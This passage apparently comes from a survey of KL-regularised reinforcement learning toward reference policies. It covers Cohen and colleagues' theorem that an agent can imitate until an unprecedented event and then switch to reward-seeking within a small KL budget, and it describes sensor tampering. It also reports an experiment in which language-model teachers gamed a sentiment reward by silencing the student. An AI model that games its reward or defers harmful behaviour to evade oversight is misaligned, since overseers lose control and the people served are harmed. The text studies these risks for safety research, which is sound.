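Several obvious repairs did not fully solve the problem. Setting a minimum variance prevents the explosion but still draws the robot toward poor guesses. Adding an entropy bonus, as Wu and colleagues did in 2019, left the variance high near the demonstrations and low away from them. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. Using a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, only reduced the problem.

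Their own remedy is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions in similar states. A function k measures the similarity. With S as the set of recorded states, the predicted variance is

k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s).

The subtracted term measures how much the records reduce the variance at state s. With a single record and k(s, s) = 1, the variance is 0.02 in a state with similarity 0.99 to the recorded one, 0.75 at similarity 0.5, and 1 at similarity 0. The clone's variance therefore grows as the robot moves into states less similar to those in the records.

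Rudner and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running robots and on a simulated five-fingered hand that had to rotate a pen or open a door. The hand received 25 demonstrations of each task and a reward only on success. It reached a stable 90% success rate at opening the door within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, an established method based on weighted imitation, needed four times as many. Another test on the door showed that a fitted reference can ruin training through its variance alone. Every reference had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. The trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and later deteriorated when the variances came from neural networks, but it succeeded almost every time when they came from the Gaussian process.

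On the running robot, one demonstration worked as well as 15. However, the method takes more computing time, which grows with the square of the number of records. Instead of 12 seconds, a round of training on that robot took 16 seconds with 1,000 records and 47 seconds with 15,000.

*XQCfD* (2026) pursues the same aim with a neural network designed so that, far from the demonstrations, its policy returns to a uniform distribution over actions. It also points out that weakening the penalty is a poor solution, because the agent then unlearns the expert's behaviour as well. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that such clones are also limited because they typically learn from errors in predicting single actions and ignore the cumulative reward.

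These remedies speed up learning by loosening the penalty in unfamiliar states. If both policies have a standard deviation of 1, shifting the mean by 0.3 gives a KL divergence of only 0.045 nats. This helps a simulated hand that has to explore, but for a controller treating patients, the penalty is weakest in the states where there are no examples from clinicians.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

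Cohen and colleagues develop this into a general argument against regularising toward an imitator, even an ideal one. Their Bayesian imitator weights many candidate models of the trusted people by prior probability and by how well each predicted those people's past actions, then predicts the next action from the weighted average.

Their argument begins with new situations, such as treating the first patient on a newly approved drug. The records contain no such decision, so candidate models of the clinicians' policy that agree on every past case may disagree on this one. The imitator has to give some probability to actions that clinicians would never take, because the records don't rule them out.

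An optimiser can exploit that remaining probability because making a rare action much more common can add little to the KL, as in the earlier examples of rare doses.

Following Occam's razor, a careful imitator gives simpler candidate policies a higher prior. It should therefore be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

Finally, Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them. The program searches for the actions that lead to the most reward and takes them, though the resulting behaviour may be complicated. If the reward is only a proxy, the result may be very bad. For example, an agent rewarded according to a sensor's reading might get the most reward by tampering with the sensor.

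### The theorem and the slow effect of more data

Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses are all possible programs. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Let U be the agent's utility function and E an event that has just happened for the first time. The theorem states that, for any target below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below about

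0.69 × ( K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d ) nats.

The factor 0.69, or ln 2, converts bits to nats, and d is a small constant. K(target) is the complexity of the product of the target value and the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues concede that this term is harder to interpret, but the target can be adjusted to make the product simple.

The proof modifies every candidate program by adding an instruction to behave as before until E happens and then search for high reward. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the modified program has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's prior weight, or about one part in a billion. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change their relative weights. When E happens, at least 2⁻³⁰ of the imitator's probability is therefore on the reward-seeking policy. An agent that follows this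 policy from then on has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 30 × 0.69, or about 21 nats, over its remaining lifetime.

The bound does not include the number of training records or any measure of how safe the trusted people are. More data help only by making new events harder to find, since an event already in the records can no longer trigger the switch. Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

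The reason is that some simple, unprecedented event always lies ahead. For example, a step counter shows a new number at every step. Most large numbers take many digits to specify, but a few, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. An agent could imitate its reference until the counter reached such a number, which adds nothing to the divergence, and then switch to different behaviour. It could also wait for a more ordinary novelty. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

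### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a small program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

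A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore built a network whose total divergence per conversation could not exceed a set limit, and trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10. They discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

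The agents drifted toward saying nothing. When the teacher sent an empty message, the student usually sent an empty reply, which the scoring program rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages also use few tokens, so more replies fit into the conversation. With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher got both agents to stay silent and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole allowance trying to silence the student and only partly succeeded.

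Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first of each pair, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

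The result bears on the fourth step because a policy that always produces a given behaviour can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference gives that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly meets a student's remarks with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agents were probably more than 10 nats from the real speakers while staying within 10 nats of the model. They relied on their judgement of the training data and did not count such conversations in it.

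### Totals per episode and averages per step

Most of the divergence arose in the first few messages. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, the reference assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. A total of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, which doesn't show that the conversation has stopped.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total limits. Although this halved the average divergence per token from the reference, the teacher sent empty messages about as often as before under the 10-nat limit and more often under the 20-nat limit, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

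The total divergence over an episode is more informative than the per-step average because it determines which behaviours the policy can produce. If a policy follows the reference except that it always produces a behaviour that has probability p under the reference, its total divergence is ln(1/p), however long the episode. The table shows what an average of 0.01 nats per step allows.

| Steps in the episode | Total divergence (nats) | Rarest behaviour that can become certain |
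|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ |

A per-step KL limit that looks strict for a short task therefore permits almost anything in a long one. An agent that runs continuously has no episodes to reset the total, so the theorem applies to the KL it accumulates over its lifetime. The probabilities in the table are those of the fitted reference. If the reference gives a behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, a limit of 10 nats lets the agent show it every time, even if real people never do.

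Developers can also look at when the divergence arises, because different patterns can have the same average per step. A large divergence near the start followed by very little suggests that the agent has switched to a different behaviour, whereas small divergences throughout suggest many slight adjustments.

### Objections to the argument

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, is not a realistic learning algorithm. They treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure in this model should make developers wary as real systems become more careful. But current networks may fail differently. The clones that Rudner and colleagues studied were too certain in unfamiliar states, so the KL penalty was high for sensible and harmful departures alike. Correcting that overconfidence would make the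 reference more like the careful imitator in the theorem.

The theorem also proves only that a policy with high reward and small divergence exists. A weak optimiser may not find it.

The experiment is small, with one reference model, one task and six agents, and the harm was no worse than rudeness from a teacher. It supports the claim that an optimiser can turn an imitator toward simple behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. It does not test the premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward. Silence was probably close to optimal for this scoring program, but it is simple whatever the reward. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of errors in the reference. Even if the reference were a perfect model of human conversation, an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats could adopt anything that people do once in 22,000 conversations.

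Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to using imitation as a safeguard at all. One argued that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when no person would take the steps that lead to it, so a limit based on human behaviour would block much of what makes a capable system useful. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this loss. They aim for decently superhuman, non-catastrophic performance and say that their approach offers no route to the best possible performance.

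They do not conclude that developers should give up KL, which they consider safer than total variation distance. Instead, they propose changing the reference.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents the alternative. Its imitator also weighs many candidate models of the demonstrator. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns it, rather than the average. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the leftover probability.

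Suppose three candidate models of the clinicians remain:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a clinician | | | | 0.17 |

The imitator never stops the infusion by itself, because one plausible model gives zero probability to the clinicians stopping it. An average of the three models would have given stopping a probability of about 2%, which an optimiser could have increased.

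This repairs the fourth step. If the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the imitator's probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's. Lower probabilities in the reference can only raise the reverse KL, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A policy at a finite divergence therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent regularised this way must also be able to decline to act, since sometimes no complete policy is close to the imitator.

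The probability that the true demonstrator always stays among the candidates is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α makes this more certain but keeps more candidates, so the imitator asks more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities add up to a finite number. With |A| actions, the expected sum is at most

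|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

They illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the travel agent's preferences, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Each run had 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula's limit is about 10⁵⁰, so even in this example the proof gives no useful prediction of how much help the imitator needs.

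The guarantee also requires that one of the candidates match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. Choosing α requires estimating that candidate's prior weight, and they have no general method for doing so. Computing the minimum is intractable for a model class broad enough to describe people, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator as a reference for a language model. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the candidates, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. If the models all miss the same possibility, they will agree and the imitator will not query the demonstrator.

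Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the request for help but drop the penalty for departing from a reference. Their agent maximises reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers losses as large as −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has much more to lose than to gain from a novel plan. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

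They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own optimising policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The second result addresses the switch at an unprecedented event in the earlier theorem. But this agent also reasons over a universal set of programs, so developers would need a computable approximation to build it. When developers can write the reference policy themselves instead of inferring it from people's behaviour, they know its exact probabilities.

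## Designing the behaviour policy before training

Developers who write the reference policy themselves still have to choose its probabilities well. The KL penalty contains no information about which actions are harmful, so safety depends largely on the probabilities they choose before training.

### What a good reference contains

Suppose a patient can receive the usual dose of a drug, a better dose that few clinicians give, or a harmful dose. The true values of these doses are 1, 3 and 0, but the learner estimates the harmful dose at 5. The table shows the expected true value of the policy that the closed-form solution gives for each of four reference policies.

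| Reference (usual / better / harmful) | Reference itself | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 80% / 20% / one in a million | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.86 | 0.00 |
| 80% / 20% / never | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 100% / never / never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The behaviour policy in the top row could describe recorded practice, and training makes it worse at every β shown. Making the better dose common and the harmful dose very rare helps a great deal, until β is so small that the harmful dose's overestimated value outweighs the KL penalty. Giving the harmful dose zero probability removes the hazard at every β. But if an overcautious designer also excludes the better dose, the policy cannot learn to use it, however good the value estimates are.

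If designers do not exclude a harmful action completely, they have to make it rare enough for the β they intend to use. With R as the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values in a state, the closed form implies

π*(a|s) ≤ π_ref(a|s) × exp(R/β).

In the example, R is 4. To be sure of keeping the probability of the harmful dose below one in 10,000 at β = 0.5, the reference policy would have to give it less than about once in 30 million decisions. Confirming this from data would take some 90 million records of that state with no harmful dose, so in practice the reference policy has to be designed to meet the limit.

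For continuous actions, the reference's spread determines how far the learner can move. If the reference is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the estimated value rises by g per unit of dose, the closed-form solution shifts the average dose by σ²g/β. If g = β = 1, the shift is 0.04 units when σ is 0.2 units and 4 units when σ is 2. Where data are sparse, g is mostly guesswork, and a wide spread lets the learner follow a bad estimate. A narrow spread keeps the learner close to the reference's average dose, which helps only if the designer has reason to trust that dose.

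The reference policy must also take as input the information that separates a safe action from a harmful one. Suppose a large insulin dose is right before a meal and dangerous otherwise, and half of all decisions come before meals. A reference policy without meal data would give the large dose half the time in both situations. A controller that always gave the large dose would then incur the same KL penalty, ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, whether or not the patient was about to eat.

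### When recorded practice is weak

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that when the reference policy is weak, no β is likely to produce a near-optimal policy. A large β caps performance near the level of the reference, while a small β lets the learner exploit errors in the reward. They argue that developers then have to correct the reward itself.

They use the same pandemic task as Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the reference policy imitates a combination of strategies that governments followed during COVID-19. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty on states and actions closed only 11% of the gap between that reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Both studies ran entirely in a simulator, so their results show how the penalty behaves with a mediocre reference but are no guide to managing a real epidemic.

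### A guide that learns safety without a task

Developers can also train a reference policy specifically for this role. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "safe guide" in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are tolerable. The guide receives no task reward. It learns to explore widely and avoid hazards by earning a reward for the distance it moves at each step and a bonus for varied actions, while keeping its expected cost from unsafe events under a limit.

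A separate policy, the student, then learns the real task using task information that the guide lacks, such as the location of a goal. The student incurs a reverse KL penalty for departing from the guide, with β equal to the weight that the algorithm places on cost. That weight rises when the student exceeds the cost limit and falls when the student stays below it, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safe.

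The student starts each training episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The method therefore allows some unsafe events and limits only their expected total.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets its cost limit in the simulator also meets the limit in the real task. They assume that every action has the same expected future cost in both settings and that the real limit is no stricter than the simulated one. If the simulator misrepresents a hazard, the guarantee no longer applies.

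The method was tested in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach targets while avoiding hazards. In the hardest of three environments, the goal, a vase and eight hazards changed position in every episode. Only the guided student and a method that relied on an expert already trained on the target task stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all three environments. Simply continuing to train a safe pre-trained policy did not keep the agent safe.

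In further tests, the KL penalty seemed to contribute little to safety during training. Keeping β constant or lowering it on a schedule slowed learning without affecting safety. But when the student collected all the data itself, it exceeded the cost limit early on. The guide seems to have prevented accidents mainly by taking control, while the penalty helped the student learn faster.

The guide also had to explore widely. A guide trained without the reward for movement was just as safe but explored less, and its students needed more experience to perform well.

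### A reference confined to a safe set

Lim and colleagues, whose behaviour policy is meant to stay within a safe set of states, either build this policy by hand or fit it to a dataset that contains only safe runs. They then learn values with the target

r + γ β ln Σ_{a′} π̃_b(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β),

where π̃_b is the behaviour policy mixed with a little of the uniform distribution. The logarithm works as a soft maximum in which an action of probability p counts at its value minus β ln(1/p). At β = 1, an action with a probability of 1% is therefore marked down by 4.6.

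In a test on a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, the learner never tried unsafe moves, so the values of those moves stayed at their initial zero. This was harmless because the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, which made zero the lowest possible value. In a task with negative rewards, zero could be the highest. If the safe actions were worth −5 and the mixture gave an untried action 1% probability, the closed-form policy at β = 1 would choose the untried action 60% of the time. Designers who mix in the uniform distribution therefore need to keep the values of untried actions low or block those actions when the policy runs.

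On the ice, the learned policy outperformed the behaviour policy that supplied its data. Training was also faster and steadier than with ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy.

The other test was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with angles beyond 9 degrees counted as unsafe. The hand-built reference imitated a standard feedback controller, with added randomness. When the cart could only be pushed left or right, the method reached the best possible score whether the reference was hand-built or fitted to data. With continuously variable forces, it still learned well from the hand-built reference but became overcautious and scored poorly with the one fitted to data.

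Lim and colleagues blame the imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. Their training procedure may have made this worse, because they fitted the final policy on states drawn from a normal distribution instead of from the dataset. The policy therefore also had to match the estimated behaviour policy in states where that estimate was only a guess.

### Blending with a model-based controller

Engineers often already have a safe controller based on an approximate model of the system. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combined such a controller with a learner by averaging their actions:

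a = w(s) a_safe + (1 − w(s)) a_learner.

The controller uses model predictive control. At each step, it forecasts the results of possible action sequences, picks the best one that stays within the safety limits and carries out that sequence's first action. The weight w(s) starts near 1 in every state, so the controller almost entirely determines the action at first. Training then adjusts w(s) to maximise the estimated value of the blended action.

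Blending the two proposed actions has an effect similar to that of a KL penalty. Tian and colleagues prove that the average blended action is a compromise between the two proposals, in which the pull toward the controller has strength w/(1 − w). This strength is 99 at w = 0.99 and 1 at w = 0.5. The method therefore amounts to a penalty whose strength varies from state to state.

The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs. An episode failed if the system crossed a safety limit.

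| Method | Glucose (insulin only) | Glucose (two hormones) | Chemical reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Controller plus an unrestricted learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |

Zero failures in 500 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%, which would be too high for many medical uses. The controller alone never failed either, so the learner improved only performance. After training, the blend earned higher returns than the controller and performed about as well as the unrestricted learner, or better, on every task.

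Tian and colleagues also made the simulated patient differ from the controller's model. Failures occurred only when two of the patient's parameters were both three eighths or less of their values in the model. In those cases the controller's own recommendations were bad, so a larger w would not have helped.

Averaging actions has a weakness that the closed-form KL solution avoids. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, the averaged action may steer into it. The controller checks its own action against the safety limits, but not the average. The weight w(s) also depends on the learner's value estimates. Tian and colleagues expect w to stay high in states that seldom appear in the training data, but the method does not count visits. A neural network that lowers w in familiar states could also lower it in unfamiliar ones.

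### Withholding information from the reference

A reference can also be useful because it lacks some information. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar et al., 2019) trains a reference alongside the agent. The agent maximises reward minus a reverse KL penalty, while the reference learns to imitate the agent using only part of the agent's information, which excludes the goal.

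Suppose a four-legged robot has a target that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The reference policy receives the robot's joint angles but not the target's position, so it learns the agent's average behaviour for each posture, which is to turn left half the time and right half the time. Turning toward the target incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats. Stumbling incurs a much larger penalty, because the agent rarely stumbles wherever the target is. The reference policy captures general habits, such as how to walk, and the agent incurs a penalty mainly when it uses information about the goal.

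In the experiments, this greatly sped up learning for robots with complex bodies that received a reward only on reaching a goal. The benefit was small or absent with simple bodies or frequent rewards. The KL divergence was low while the robot walked between targets and rose when it had to stop and turn. Galashov and colleagues also reused a trained reference on a new box-moving task. The reference sped up learning more when the original task was similar to the new one.

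In the next experiment, an agent in simulated mazes had 648 possible actions. A uniform reference, equivalent to the common practice of rewarding varied actions, performed worst. A learned reference that ignored the agent's surroundings did much better, because it had learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward only 10%. The advantage disappeared when the agent used a small, hand-picked set of actions. Choosing the action set also designs a reference, since it gives every other action zero probability.

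None of these experiments measured safety. The reference copies whatever earns the agent reward, so it would also copy habits that exploit a faulty reward. Designers of a safety reference need to choose carefully which information to hide from it. Yang and colleagues gave their safe guide information about the hazards but not about the goal, so it could learn to avoid harm without steering the student toward any particular task.

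### Fixed and moving references

Designers must also decide whether the reference should change during training. In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed reference makes offline learners too conservative when the data are poor. They began with a standard method that penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. For Gaussian policies with fixed variance, this is equivalent to a KL penalty. As they weakened the penalty, scores on simulated robots rose and then fell.

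Their alternative penalises distance from a running average of the learner's own earlier policies. After every update, the reference's parameters θ_ref move a small step τ toward the policy's parameters θ:

θ_ref ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ_ref.

The starting reference is a policy already trained to stay near the data. On six datasets from partly trained robots, the average score rose from 63 with the standard method to 83, where 100 is expert performance. On six datasets that contained expert behaviour, it rose only from 102 to 105.

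As in trust-region methods, a moving reference does not limit total drift. Liu and colleagues found that a larger τ moved the policy away from the data faster, and that scores fell once it had moved too far. They prove that the reference improves almost steadily, but the guarantee at each step weakens as the reference gets further from the behaviour policy. They treat that distance as a constant, which is correct for a single update, but the distance can grow over training.

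Developers can reduce τ when scores fall, but only if they can test the policy in the environment. Liu and colleagues also raised their average score on the poorer datasets from 83 to 87 by starting every run from the best-performing initial policy, which requires the same kind of testing.

A compromise is to replace the reference a small, fixed number of times. In one variant, Liu and colleagues replaced the original reference once with the pre-trained policy and then kept it fixed. This still outperformed keeping the original reference throughout, especially on the poorer datasets. For normal distributions with equal variance, k replacements, each within δ nats of the last, keep the final policy within k²δ nats of the original. For example, two replacements at 0.01 nats each keep it within 0.04 nats. Developers could also review each new reference before training continues.

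Updating the reference policy does not repair a faulty reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest policy after every round in two of their comparison methods and found no substantial improvement. The robot datasets that Liu and colleagues used had correct rewards, so moving away from poor data usually meant moving toward better behaviour. With a faulty reward, each new reference can include some of the reward exploitation that the original reference would have discouraged.

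### Does a good reference presuppose a solution?

One objection is that anyone who can specify good behaviour in every situation has already solved most of the task, and some of the experiments support it. The hand-built reference that Lim and colleagues used on the ice already favoured the best route, and their feedback controller could already balance the pole. Galashov and colleagues sped up learning with a reference trained on the same task with full information, but they acknowledge that this regularises toward an existing solution.

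The usual reply is that harmful behaviour is easier to specify than excellent behaviour. The safe guide never learned where any goal was, yet its students learned to reach goals quickly. Tian and colleagues' controller needed only safety limits, a simple objective and a rough model, and the learner then improved on it. Even the policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving, which drove badly by itself, made self-play policies collide less often and less severely.

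This reply is sound for many engineering problems, but recognising harm is easier than avoiding it. A clinician can see that a glucose reading of 40 mg/dL is dangerous, but insulin acts for hours, and the dose that caused the reading may have seemed ordinary. A safe reference policy has to rule out that earlier dose, which requires a good model or a simulator in which mistakes do no damage. Doing nothing is not always safe either, since a patient with very high glucose needs treatment.

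The objection is strongest where nobody can list the harms in advance. Engineers can write down a reactor's temperature and concentration limits, and a controller can check them at every step. But an agent with broad access to a company's computers could cause damage in ways its designers never considered, so a reference written beforehand would be incomplete. A reference that requests help when uncertain, like the pessimistic imitator, suits such an agent better, provided that someone is available to answer and can recognise the danger.
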